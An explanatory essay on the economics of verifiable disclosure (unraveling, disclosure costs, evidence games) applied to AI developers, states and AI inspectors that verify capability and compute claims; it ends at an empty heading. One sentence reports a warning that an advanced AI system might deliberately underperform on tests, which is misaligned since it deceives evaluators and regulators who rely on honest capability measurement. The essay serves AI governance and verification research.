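# Verifiable disclosure and unraveling: would cheap AI verification make states and developers reveal what their AI can do?

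## Why does silence count as bad news when a claim can be checked?

The economics of verifiable disclosure deals with facts that one party knows and could prove, but does not have to. For example, a seller knows how good a product is, a job applicant knows her exam results, and an AI developer knows how its unreleased model did on a test. Under the right conditions, the informed party ends up proving the fact even when it is unflattering, because everyone else takes silence as a sign of something worse. Economists call the step-by-step process that leads to this outcome unraveling.

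The result matters for AI because a few companies and governments know much that outsiders would like to know, such as how capable the best internal model is and how well its safeguards hold up. AI systems might also be able to check claims about these things more cheaply than human inspectors, and without passing on everything they see. If they could, outsiders would have reason to suspect bad news when a developer or state kept quiet about its AI. Whether that suspicion would make it disclose depends on the conditions.

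### Talk, proof and costly signals

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a finished model. The developer knows the model's score on some measure of capability, but the buyer does not, so the score is the developer's private information. The developer is the sender, the party that chooses whether to disclose the private information, and the score is the sender's type. The buyer is the audience, the party that draws conclusions from what the sender says or leaves unsaid. The same terms apply to a state deciding what to show a rival, or a company facing a regulator.

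The developer can announce that the model is excellent. Economists call this cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. A developer with a poor model can say the same, so the buyer learns very little. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The patient cannot check the claim, partly because it is too vague for anyone to know what would count as checking it.

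Verifiable evidence is evidence that a sender cannot fake, though the sender can still stay silent or tell only part of the truth. Grossman's standard example is the weight of a diamond, which any neutral party with a scale can confirm. For the developer, the evidence might be a test that the buyer runs on the model.

*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) distinguishes these situations by the messages each type of sender can send. With cheap talk, every type can send the same messages. With full verifiability, each type has at least one message that no other type can send, such as a certified score of exactly 4. Partial verifiability lies in between, where at least one type has no message that only it can send. A live demonstration is often partially verifiable in this sense. A developer whose model scores 3 can show the buyer a model that solves problems at level 3, but so can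 a developer whose model scores 5.

Costly signalling also differs from proof, though people often confuse the two. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, cites the best-known case, Michael Spence's account of higher education, in which talented workers buy more education than less talented ones to show employers their talent. Less talented workers could buy the same education, but they find it not worth the price, which is why a degree is informative. The developer could try something similar by promising customers a large payment each time the model fails. A developer with a weak model could make the same promise, but would lose money on it.

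A costly signal works only if sending it is a real burden, and a heavier one for weak senders than for strong ones. Verifiable evidence can work without meeting either condition. Grossman adds that buyers in Spence's work on warranties need to know how warranties and quality have been related in the market, while a buyer who can check a claim needs no experience with the seller. This matters for AI because a buyer or a rival state may face a kind of system that nobody has sold or deployed before.

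### Five possible scores

In a numerical example, the developer's model has a score of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the buyer initially considers each score equally likely. The developer knows the score and can prove it for free. The buyer pays a price equal to the score it expects, so a model with a proven score of 4 sells for 4, and an unproven model sells for the average score of the models whose developers would stay silent.

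If every developer stays silent whatever its score, the buyer learns nothing and pays the average, (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3. A developer with a 5 then loses 2 by staying silent, and a developer with a 4 loses 1, so both would rather prove their scores. Once the buyer realises this, it knows that an unproven model can only be a 1, a 2 or a 3, and it pays less for one.

| Scores of the developers still silent | Price of silence | Who gains by disclosing |
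|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Developers with 4 or 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | A developer with 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | A developer with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The developer with a 3 has no reason to disclose at first, since the buyer already pays 3 for a model whose developer stays silent. It discloses only because stronger developers have done so, which lowers the price the buyer will pay the developers who remain silent. The developer with a 2 benefited when everyone was silent, collecting 3 for a model worth 2, but it too ends up proving a score it would much rather have hidden. At the end, the buyer pays only 1 for a model whose developer stays silent, and knows the score of every model, including that one.

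The steps in the table need not play out over time. A buyer who can follow the reasoning reaches the conclusion in the last row immediately, and a developer who expects this discloses at once.

Nor does the outcome depend on the scores being equally likely. Suppose that the buyer starts out very optimistic, giving a 96 percent chance to a score of 5 and 1 percent to each of the others. Silence now pays 4.9 at first, so a developer with a 5 gains a mere 0.1 by proving it. That is still a gain, and disclosure is free, so it does. The remaining scores average 2.5, developers with a 3 or a 4 disclose, and from there the process runs down to 1 as before. The buyer's good opinion of the industry protects nobody. (It does make the first step fragile, because a disclosure cost of 0.2 would be enough to stop it.)

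### The general result

The claim is that if disclosure is free, each sender can prove its exact type, and every sender wants the audience to think its type is as high as possible, then the audience learns every sender's type in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no sender gains by changing what it does, and the audience's beliefs fit what senders actually do.

Suppose that senders of more than one type stay silent. The audience treats each of them as having the average type of the silent group. That average is below the highest type in the group, so a sender of the highest type does better by proving its type, and it will disclose. Therefore, at most one type can stay silent, however likely each type is. That type must be the lowest, because if the audience took silence as a sign of a higher type, senders of the lowest type would stay silent too.

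Unraveling depends on the audience assuming that a silent sender has the worst type consistent with its silence. This suspicion follows from the incentives. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) separates two claims. It is easy to see that if the audience assumes the worst, no sender gains by hiding, so full disclosure is one possible equilibrium. The stronger claim is that no other equilibrium exists, because every group of types that the audience lumps together contains some sender who strictly prefers to stand apart. In the five-score example, a generous buyer who kept paying 3 for silence would soon notice that it was overpaying.

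Instead of staying silent or proving everything, a sender can make a statement that is true but vague. Grossman allows for this by letting the sender name any set of possibilities that includes the truth. In his example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may not lie about the number inside. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, and a developer who reports that its model scores "at least 3" should likewise expect others to conclude that it scores exactly 3.

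Milgrom reaches the same conclusion by comparing what senders are paid with what their types are worth. Each sender can always prove its type, so none accepts less than its type is worth. If the audience's beliefs are right on average, it pays on average exactly what the types are worth, which is 3 in the five-score example. Since no sender gets less than its type is worth and the average payment equals the average worth, no sender gets more either, so concealment can't raise a sender's payment.

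### Where the argument came from

The argument began with the "lemons" problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they pay a price based on average quality, which is too low for owners of good cars, so those owners keep their cars. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if owners of above-average goods can have the quality certified instead of leaving the market. Viscusi drew his examples from labour markets and described certification as a process that "unravels from the top down". The incentive is much the same as in Akerlof's market, and owners of the best goods again act first, but certification reveals information and trade can continue.

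Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, brought disclosure into the study of company takeovers, and Grossman generalised their result in an article the following year. He thought it fairly obvious that when many sellers compete, the good ones will set themselves apart from the bad. He focused on the harder case of a single seller with a new product, whose customers have never dealt with the seller before and never will again. Such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Grossman called it "remarkable" that even this seller does best by disclosing everything if its customers reason correctly.

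This brings to mind a leading AI developer with a product unlike anything its customers have used. Grossman argued that when disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying is enough, and that also compelling disclosure adds nothing useful and may do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. He warned readers to treat this conclusion with extreme caution when disclosure is costly.

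Milgrom gave the argument its modern form as a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom noticed that if the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says, the salesman may as well say nothing informative, and then neither has a reason to change. He ruled this out by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one, since it would be strange to ignore precise and checked information. With that requirement, the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium, and the buyer's attitude is one of "extreme skepticism".

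### Bargains that fail for want of proof

So far only a price has been at stake, but when two parties bargain under threat, ignorance can lead to war. War is destructive enough that some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why even fully rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to keeping a bargain. Cheap talk doesn't solve the information problem. A strong state would say it is strong to get better terms, but a weak state would say the same, so a rival discounts both claims. If proving strength took no effort and carried no risk, a strong state would prove it, and its rival would treat a state that offered no proof as weak, ideally without having to inspect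 it. The two could then settle on terms that matched their real strength.

A small example shows why the war happens. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. Country B wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so a strong B expects 0.6 from fighting and a weak B expects 0.2. Country A thinks both equally likely and makes a single offer. If A offers 0.6, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, only a weak B accepts, so A gets 0.8 half the time and a war worth 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.5. A therefore makes the low offer and fights whenever B is strong. If a strong B could prove its strength, both countries would prefer any deal that gave B between 0.6 and 0.8 to war.

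The party that discloses gains only if it receives part of what the proof saves. If A can dictate terms, it will offer a proven strong B exactly 0.6, which is no more than B expects from fighting, so B has nothing to gain by proving its strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) apply this reasoning to AI in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. They suggest that computer systems could become much better than people at making their inner workings legible to one another, and that the mere possibility of verifiable revelation is often enough to avoid the losses that private information causes. But proof of present strength does not address Fearon's other cause of war, the inability to commit. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems would be the larger danger in the period before one state builds a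 superintelligent AI.

### What the argument takes for granted

The proof is short because it relies on the six assumptions below, each of which can fail. Cheap AI verification would help with some of them far more than with others. The verifier considered here is an AI inspector, a system that examines confidential material and reports only the type of result that both sides agreed on beforehand.

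1. *Disclosure is free.* Grossman himself noted that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, since a sender whose type is only a little better than the silent average will not pay to show it. An AI inspector could cut the price of expert labour, although the sender would still have to prepare its material and give the inspector access.

2. *The audience knows that the sender has evidence.* Milgrom's buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without that, a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. If an AI inspector could produce evidence about any model on request, having no evidence would stop being a believable excuse.

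3. *Evidence can prove the exact type.* This is more than the argument needs when every sender wants to look better, because each sender then only has to set itself apart from those below it, and "at least six apples" does that. Lower-bound evidence, which proves that a system can do at least a certain thing, is therefore enough for a developer that wants to impress. A developer or state that wants to reassure needs upper-bound evidence, proof that a system, or everything it has, can do no more than a certain thing. An AI inspector with access to internal records might supply some of that, but it can vouch only for what it has been allowed to see.

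4. *Every sender wants the audience to think its type higher.* Ali and colleagues give a plain counterexample: a buyer who proves to a monopolist how much she values a product will find that the price has risen to match. In such settings they find that a wide range of outcomes can last, from full disclosure to none. AI capability has some of this character, since the same score may attract customers and alarm a regulator. Cheaper verification does not change what senders want the audience to believe, so it is of little use here.

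5. *Proof reveals nothing else that harms the sender.* DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see its army, except that the inspectors would also learn the location of its weak point, which the rival could then attack. The country may prefer to keep its secret and fight. This is where an AI inspector looks most promising, because it could in principle report the army's strength and nothing about the weak point.

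6. *The audience draws the sceptical inference.* A buyer who does not stop to wonder why a score is missing will go on paying for silence, and experiments with real people give some reason to worry about this. AI might help on the audience's side too, if buyers and regulators used it to list the results that a developer could have published and did not.

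## What if proof is costly, or nobody knows whether you have it?

Unraveling reaches the worst type only if proof is free and the audience knows that the sender could supply it. Economists showed in the 1980s that when either condition fails, good types still disclose and bad types stay silent. The type at the boundary between the two groups is the disclosure threshold.

A simple model shows where the threshold lies. Suppose a sender's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its payoff equals the type the audience expects it to have.

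### A price for proof

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia, in an article of 1983, studied senders who must pay to disclose. Call the cost c, so that a sender of type x who proves it ends up with x − c. Call the threshold t. The silent senders then have types between 0 and t, so the audience pays their average, t/2. A sender exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, which gives

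t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

At a cost of 0.2, the bottom 40 percent of senders stay silent, compared with only the bottom 10 percent at a cost of 0.05. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses, because even a sender of type 1 would keep no more than 0.5, which is what each sender gets when everyone stays silent.

The process begins as it did with the five scores but stops before everyone discloses. With a cost of 0.2, a silent sender at first receives 0.5, so senders above 0.7 disclose. The payoff from silence then falls to 0.35, so those above 0.55 disclose too, and then to 0.275, so those above 0.475 join them. Each drop in the threshold is half the previous one, and the threshold settles at 0.4. The payoff from silence is now 0.2, so a sender of type 0.39, who would keep only 0.19 after proving it, stays silent.

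The precision of the evidence matters as well as its cost. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's results that the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the sender more. Suppose a test is so rough that the best result justifies an expectation of only 0.75, while the worst still justifies 0.25. The condition becomes t − c = (0.25 + t)/2, so at a cost of 0.2 the threshold is 0.65, and 80 percent of senders stay silent instead of 40. A cheap but imprecise AI inspector could therefore draw out fewer disclosures than an expensive, precise one.

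Costs also strongly deter disclosure when neighbouring types are nearly alike. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the sender's private information is the age of its latest observation of something that keeps changing. A small difference in age matters less as observations get older, so any positive cost of certification rules out full disclosure. Similarly, a developer whose last full evaluation was 20 months ago would gain very little by proving that it was not 21 months ago.

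When proof becomes cheaper, senders may spend more on it in total. At a cost of 0.4, the top 20 percent of senders pay for proof, and spending averages 0.08 across all senders. At 0.2, the top 60 percent pay and the average rises to 0.12. The audience pays 0.5 on average in both cases, so in this model the extra spending only moves money from some senders to others. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that a government should subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that nobody could misrepresent anything.

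### Evidence that may not exist

Disclosure costs cannot explain every case of silence. Company managers are often reluctant to release an earnings forecast even when releasing it would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain this reluctance with a model in which the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who does have evidence can pretend not to. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further.

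Suppose that disclosure is free, but the sender has evidence only with probability p and cannot prove that it has none. The audience now hears nothing from two kinds of sender. Those without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all senders, and their average type is 1/2. Those who have evidence but fall below the threshold make up a share pt, and their average type is t/2. Since the audience cannot tell them apart, it pays the average of the combined group:

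price of silence = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / (1 − p + pt).

A sender at the threshold gets t by disclosing, so t must equal this price. Multiplying out gives pt² = (1 − p)(1 − 2t), and adding (1 − p)t² to both sides turns this into

t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)².

Write s for the square root of 1 − p. Then t = s(1 − t), and therefore t = s/(1 + s).

| Chance that a sender has evidence | Threshold | Silent senders, as a share of all | Senders hiding evidence, as a share of all |
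|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 21% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 9% |

When the chance of having evidence rises from 50 to 90 percent, the share of senders who hide a bad result hardly changes. The threshold below which they hide results falls, but more senders have evidence they could hide. The threshold depends on the square root of the share without evidence, so cutting that share tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 percent, lowers the threshold by a factor of less than three. When 99 percent of senders have evidence, nine out of ten silent senders are hiding it, and hiding is still worthwhile because the tenth has none.

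The same difficulty arises when the audience knows that the sender has some evidence but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. The manager later shows investors a trading record, but they do not know when trading began, so he can leave out bad early months. However long the record is, they cannot rule out worse months before it. Similarly, customers of a developer that publishes its last six evaluations cannot rule out worse earlier results unless they know when the evaluations started.

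### When a cost does not stop unraveling

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers both obstacles in one model. Only the sender knows its own cost of disclosure, and it discloses when its type minus that cost is at least the price it would get by staying silent. If the cost is the same for everyone, the model reduces to that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If the cost is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, it reduces to Dye's, since a sender with no evidence is like one whose cost of showing it is infinite.

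In the model, if the worst type is worth zero, unraveling to full disclosure is a possible equilibrium if and only if no sender's cost of proof exceeds its type. A fixed cost violates this condition. For example, if proof costs 0.05, a sender of type 0.03 would lose 0.02 by proving its type, while silence never leaves it with less than zero.

A cost that shrinks with the sender's type can meet the condition. Suppose proof takes 30 percent of whatever the sender's type is worth, perhaps because a developer with a weaker model has less to document. The best sender keeps 0.7 by disclosing, which beats the 0.5 that silent senders get at first, and disclosure then spreads down through the types to zero. If proof takes 60 percent, the best sender keeps only 0.4, so everyone can stay silent and get 0.5. But if the audience already valued silent senders at zero, every sender would rather disclose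 and keep 40 percent. So at 60 percent, full disclosure and complete silence are both equilibria.

In the costless case, the incentives alone forced the audience to be sceptical. Here the audience could be more or less sceptical, and either attitude would prove correct. Bertomeu and colleagues think the less sceptical one is more plausible. A sender could tell the audience to treat its silence as meaning that it is average among the senders who gain from being read that way. Exactly those senders would say this, so the audience would have reason to believe it. By this standard, full unraveling survives only where no equilibrium with less disclosure exists.

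The effect of a fixed cost also depends heavily on how bad the worst types might be. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which types have no lower limit and extremely bad ones are fairly common. However far the threshold falls below the middle of the range, the average silent sender is exactly 1 worse than a sender at the threshold. A sender at the threshold therefore always gains 1 by disclosing, so a fixed cost below 1 never stops the unraveling. Safety claims may sometimes resemble this case. If an audience fears that silence conceals a possible catastrophe, and not just a mediocre score, a moderate cost is a poor reason to stay silent.

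The three economists tested the model on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could issue earnings forecasts. With a single threshold, companies would never publish news below it, but many published bad news. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged about 1.8 standard deviations of company earnings, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Taken literally, this means the cost was negative roughly a third of the time, so that disclosure was itself a benefit. The estimates assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news, and they change considerably if this is wrong.

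Errors in how the audience reads a report can also sustain unraveling. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that a sender just above the threshold for disclosing benefits from such errors, because the audience partly mistakes it for a better type. If types follow a bell curve, and the disclosure cost and the reading error each equal one standard deviation of types, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. Above a critical cost there are two equilibria, and in one of them a higher cost leads to more disclosure. The full-disclosure result does not hold for every distribution of types. If there is a worst type, full disclosure is impossible once the cost exceeds the gap between the average type and the worst.

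### What cheap verification would change

If everyone knows that every sender has evidence, AI verification that cuts a fixed cost of proof by three quarters also cuts the silent group by three quarters. If some senders may lack evidence, a lower cost achieves much less. For example, with a cost of 0.05 and a 90 percent chance that a sender has evidence, the threshold for disclosure is 0.29. Making proof free lowers the threshold only to 0.24, while keeping the cost at 0.05 and giving every sender evidence lowers it to 0.10.

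Full unraveling also requires common knowledge that every developer can get its model verified. This means that buyers know it, developers know that buyers know it, and so on. Suppose that verification is free and available to every developer, but buyers think that one in ten cannot get it. Buyers will pay 0.24 for an unverified model, so every developer whose model is worth less than that will stay silent. Even if buyers then learned the truth, developers who did not know that buyers had learned it would still expect to be paid 0.24 for an unverified model and would still withhold their results.

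A standard test open to all could create much of this common knowledge. The organisation running it would have to publish its terms, accept any developer's model, and have enough capacity that no developer could blame a waiting list for not being tested. Price matters too, since a fee that is trivial for a large company might give a small one a believable excuse for skipping the test.

A test by invitation is weaker, because outsiders cannot tell whether an untested developer refused or was never invited. A public register could settle this by recording who was invited, when, on what terms, and how they answered. The testing organisation should make the entries, since a developer that refused has little reason to report it. The terms need to be public because a developer may refuse to protect trade secrets or because it fears a bad result, and readers could not tell which from the word "declined"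 alone.

Even a good register covers only the developers and models that its keeper knows about. A company may have an internal model that outsiders have never heard of, and a state can deny having a programme at all. "We have nothing to test" then remains a possible explanation for silence, however cheap the test. (A developer may also simply choose not to run a test, although this is harder to pass off as bad luck when anyone can have one.)

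Penalties for hiding evidence can offset some of this. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, call them concealment costs and cite the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In the simple model with free disclosure and a 90 percent chance of having evidence, an expected penalty of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.24 to 0.09. Raising the chance of having evidence to 99 percent has about the same effect. But someone must first discover the concealment, for example through an audit or a whistleblower.

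### Does rivalry bring out more?

Competition may not force disclosure when there is no register or penalty. Kartik and colleagues find that its effect depends on whether senders face a cost for disclosing or a penalty for concealing. In their model, several senders may each hold a separate piece of evidence about one shared fact, such as whether a particular kind of safeguard works. If disclosure is free and concealment carries no penalty, rivals don't change a sender's threshold for disclosing. The audience still learns more because it hears from more senders.

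When disclosure is costly, rivals make each sender disclose less. The sender of type 0.4 in the earlier example faces a cost of 0.2, and the audience would take it for a 0.2 if it stayed silent. If another sender might provide evidence on the same question, the first expects that evidence, on average, to move the audience from 0.2 towards 0.4, which it believes is the truth. Silence is then less damaging, so the first sender stays silent. Penalties for concealment reverse the effect. A sender at the threshold then has evidence worse than what the audience infers from silence, so it expects a rival's evidence to count against it, and disclosing becomes more attractive.

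A second source can leave the audience worse off. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, disclosure costs a sender 0.36, and moving the audience from certainty that a claim is false to certainty that it is true is worth 1. One sender acting alone discloses both of its favourable kinds of evidence. Two senders with opposing interests each disclose only the most favourable kind, and the average squared error of the audience's estimate rises from 0.186 to 0.190. Raising the cost to 0.38 makes possible an equilibrium in which the error returns to 0.186, so a lower cost can hurt the audience. The loss is small and the costs are very high, so the example proves only that this can happen. Emons and Fluet similarly find in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* that competing parties for whom reporting is costly typically never reveal everything, and that the audience may do better by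 barring one of them.

The results change when two senders hold the same evidence. A developer and the cloud company that sells access to its model might both know the model's score and both want it to look good. If disclosure is free and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding the score, they count as one sender with a 99 percent chance in Kartik and colleagues' analysis. The threshold in the simple model then falls from 0.24 to 0.09. If the second sender is instead a critic who wants the score to look bad, both sides disclose less than they would alone. When neither discloses the score, the audience has to allow that the critic may be withholding a good one.

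Rival AI developers mostly have evidence about different facts, because each knows about its own models, so none of these results applies to them directly. Rivalry could still matter by changing the audience's belief about who has access to verification, which Kartik and colleagues take as given in their model. If four of the five leading developers publish results from the same inspector, customers will find it hard to believe that the fifth had no way to get its models inspected.

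## What could an AI inspector prove about a model or a developer?

So far, a sender with a score of 4 could prove that score. A real inspection of an AI model produces only a record that one model, set up in a certain way, got a certain result on one test on one day. Whether silence unravels depends on what the audience can conclude from that record and which other developers could have obtained the same one.

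### The five steps of a check

Suppose a developer wants to prove to a buyer that its unreleased model is good at finding software faults. The two must first agree on a claim that someone can check. They could use "finds at least 60 of these 100 faults, with ten attempts at each", but "excellent at finding faults" is too vague to check, like Grossman's best ulcer doctor. An AI system could draft such claims and look for loopholes, but it can't decide what the two sides will accept. Even a precise claim may not be useful. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that even if a model verifiably scores below some limit, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the risk people care about.

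Next, the two sides settle the test's tasks and scoring rules, and the time and tools the model gets. The developer shouldn't see the tasks in advance, because it could train the model on them. But a developer that cannot see the test may worry about what else the test does. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), recommends work on "meta-evaluations", which check that a private test does what its owner claims and has no secret purpose. The report acknowledges that these may never be perfect. AI labour should help a good deal at this step, since an AI system can write new tasks for every inspection.

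The inspector must then tie the result to one particular model, or the developer could submit a strong model for testing and sell a weak one. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's file. Anyone with the file can recompute the string, but finding a different file that gives the same string is practically impossible. The developer can therefore share the string without handing over the model. Computing a hash already takes little work, so AI labour saves almost nothing here. It is much harder to show that the file with this hash is the one running on the machines serving the buyer. In a summary of the report, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

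AI labour probably saves the most effort in running the test. An AI inspector can set up the tools, try different instructions, read long transcripts and grade the answers for thousands of attempts at once. The developer still has to provide access, and somebody has to pay for the computing time.

Finally, the inspector reports the agreed result, perhaps just a yes or no, and withholds the rest. This takes little effort unless something has gone wrong. A hash that fails to match could mean cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the inspection software, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate such failures, and people will probably have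 to make the final judgement.

### At least 3, or at most 3?

Passing a test is evidence that a model has at least the tested level of capability. Harack and colleagues call it trivial for a state to show that it has a capability, since the state can just use it. They say the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Showing that you lack a capability is far harder, and may take a lot of evidence of several kinds.

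Suppose the inspector finds that a model scores 3. Before reporting "at most 3", it would have to rule out that the model could score 4 with better instructions, more attempts, better tools or a little further training. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an advanced AI system might also deliberately underperform on a test. Even if the inspector could settle all this for one model, the developer might have a better one.

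More testing narrows some of these gaps. Say the inspector has the model make 1,000 independent attempts at a level 4 task, and all of them fail. If the model's true success rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 percent. The inspector can be fairly confident that the model succeeds less than three times in a thousand with those instructions and tools. The calculation does not cover instructions that nobody has tried. An AI inspector can try many more of them than a human team with the same budget, so repeated failure would be stronger evidence that the model cannot do the task, though still not proof.

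The same goes for further training. An inspector could spend $1 million on training the model and report that it still did not reach level 4. That is reassuring if the worry is a thief with $1 million to spend, but much less so if it is a rival state with $100 million.

Many safety claims also need upper-bound evidence. A developer has to show that no request gets around its safeguards, while a critic needs only one request that does. A developer who wants to impress can therefore prove what its model can do more easily than it can prove that its safeguards hold.

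### Who can pass for whom

This asymmetry fits a general model in *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017). A sender holds some pieces of evidence and can show all or only some of them, so it can pass for a sender with less evidence but not for one with more. Every sender wants the highest reward it can get, and the audience wants to give each sender the reward it deserves. Hart and colleagues show that the audience can separate senders with more evidence from those with less only if the senders with more evidence also deserve a higher reward.

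A demonstration of AI capability can prove that a model reaches at least a certain level, but not that it can go no higher. A developer with a level 5 model can stop after passing the level 3 test, but it cannot pass the level 5 test with a level 3 model.

If a high score is good news, this is enough for silence to unravel in the five-score example, as it was with Grossman's boxes of apples. Each developer demonstrates the highest score its model can reach, and nobody has to prove that their model can do no more.

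Now suppose the audience is a regulator that restricts developers with high scores. Each developer's burden equals the score the regulator expects it to have. If everyone is silent, the regulator expects 3. A developer with a 1 then bears restrictions meant for a 3, so it wants to prove its model is weak. But it can only show that its model passes level 1, which every other developer can show too. If a developer demonstrates level 2, the regulator can rule out only a score of 1, so its estimate rises to 3.5, the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every developer therefore stays silent, and the regulator's estimate stays at 3.

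The regulator cannot avoid this by being more lenient towards developers who demonstrate some capability. If it treated developers who demonstrated level 2 more leniently than silent ones, every developer with a score of 2 or more would demonstrate level 2. Only developers with a score of 1 would stay silent, and the regulator would then have good reason to be most lenient towards silence.

Hart and colleagues prove that in an evidence game the audience gains nothing by promising in advance how it will reward evidence, so a regulator could not fix the problem by promising to restrict developers less if they disclose. Their example is a dean who wants to pay each professor what he is worth. A professor with proof of failure, such as a rejected paper, is worth 30, and one with no evidence is worth 60. To get the first professor to show the rejection, the dean would have to pay more for bad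 evidence than for none, even though the professor with no evidence is worth twice as much. Similarly, a developer with a 5 would prove it only if the regulator then restricted that developer no more than silent ones, and in that case the proof would be of no use to the regulator. The result covers only how the audience rewards the evidence it sees, so it does not rule out fining developers for concealment or inspecting them without their consent.

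Silence is not suspicious in this case, because every developer would choose it. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, make a similar point with a centrist politician who knows whether the country needs left-wing or right-wing policies. If voters knew too, they would replace her with a challenger from that side, so she prefers to say nothing in either case. She can tell voters this, and they then have no reason to treat her silence as evidence of which policies the country needs.

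Upper-bound evidence would change the outcome. If developers could prove "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on, those with a 1 or a 2 would do so immediately. The regulator would then expect 4 from a silent developer, so developers with a 3 would disclose, followed by those with a 4, until only those with a 5 stayed silent. A looser bound would also work. If an inspector could only certify one level above the true score, "at most 2" would still identify a developer with a 1, because one with a 2 could get nothing better than "at most 3". Upper-bound evidence fails when stronger developers can get the same certificate.

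### Is this the best model you have?

A developer with a stronger model can often get a certificate of low capability by submitting a weaker one. If its best model scores 5, it probably still has last year's model, which scores 3. Even if the inspector examines the old model perfectly and correctly certifies that it scores at most 3, the regulator won't know what other models the developer has. Testing one model therefore can't put an upper bound on the developer's capability without completeness, meaning proof that the inspected model is the best one it holds.

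Baker and colleagues distinguish checking what a developer or state has declared from searching for what it has left out. Inspectors searching for omissions have to establish that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors can start from declarations, which are concrete and limited in number, and look for omissions using other sources such as satellite images and intelligence. Inspectors can also use the fact that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less it has left for secret work.

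The accounting has to cover nearly all of a developer's computing to rule out a second leading model. A developer with 100,000 chips has 1.2 million chip-months of computing a year. If training a leading model takes 20,000 chips for three months, that is 60,000 chip-months, or 5 percent of the total. The developer could account for 95 percent of its computing and still have trained a second leading model with the rest. If better methods halve the computing needed, it has to account for more than 97.5 percent.

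Even a perfect account covers only the chips that inspectors know about and the period for which they have records. A state might make chips in secret, although Harack and colleagues note that the money and skilled people needed to do so are also limited. A developer may have trained a model before the records began, or bought or stolen one. Copying a model takes almost no computing, though running it on a large scale takes a lot.

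People are another source of evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, states could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews fairly easily, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An AI inspector could also read a company's invoices, chip logs and internal messages for signs of an undeclared project. It could read far more than human auditors, so the company would have to falsify many more records consistently. This seems much more likely to work on a company, which has outside suppliers and employees who leave for competitors, than on a state that controls its own suppliers and can threaten its staff.

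### What hardware checks could establish, and when

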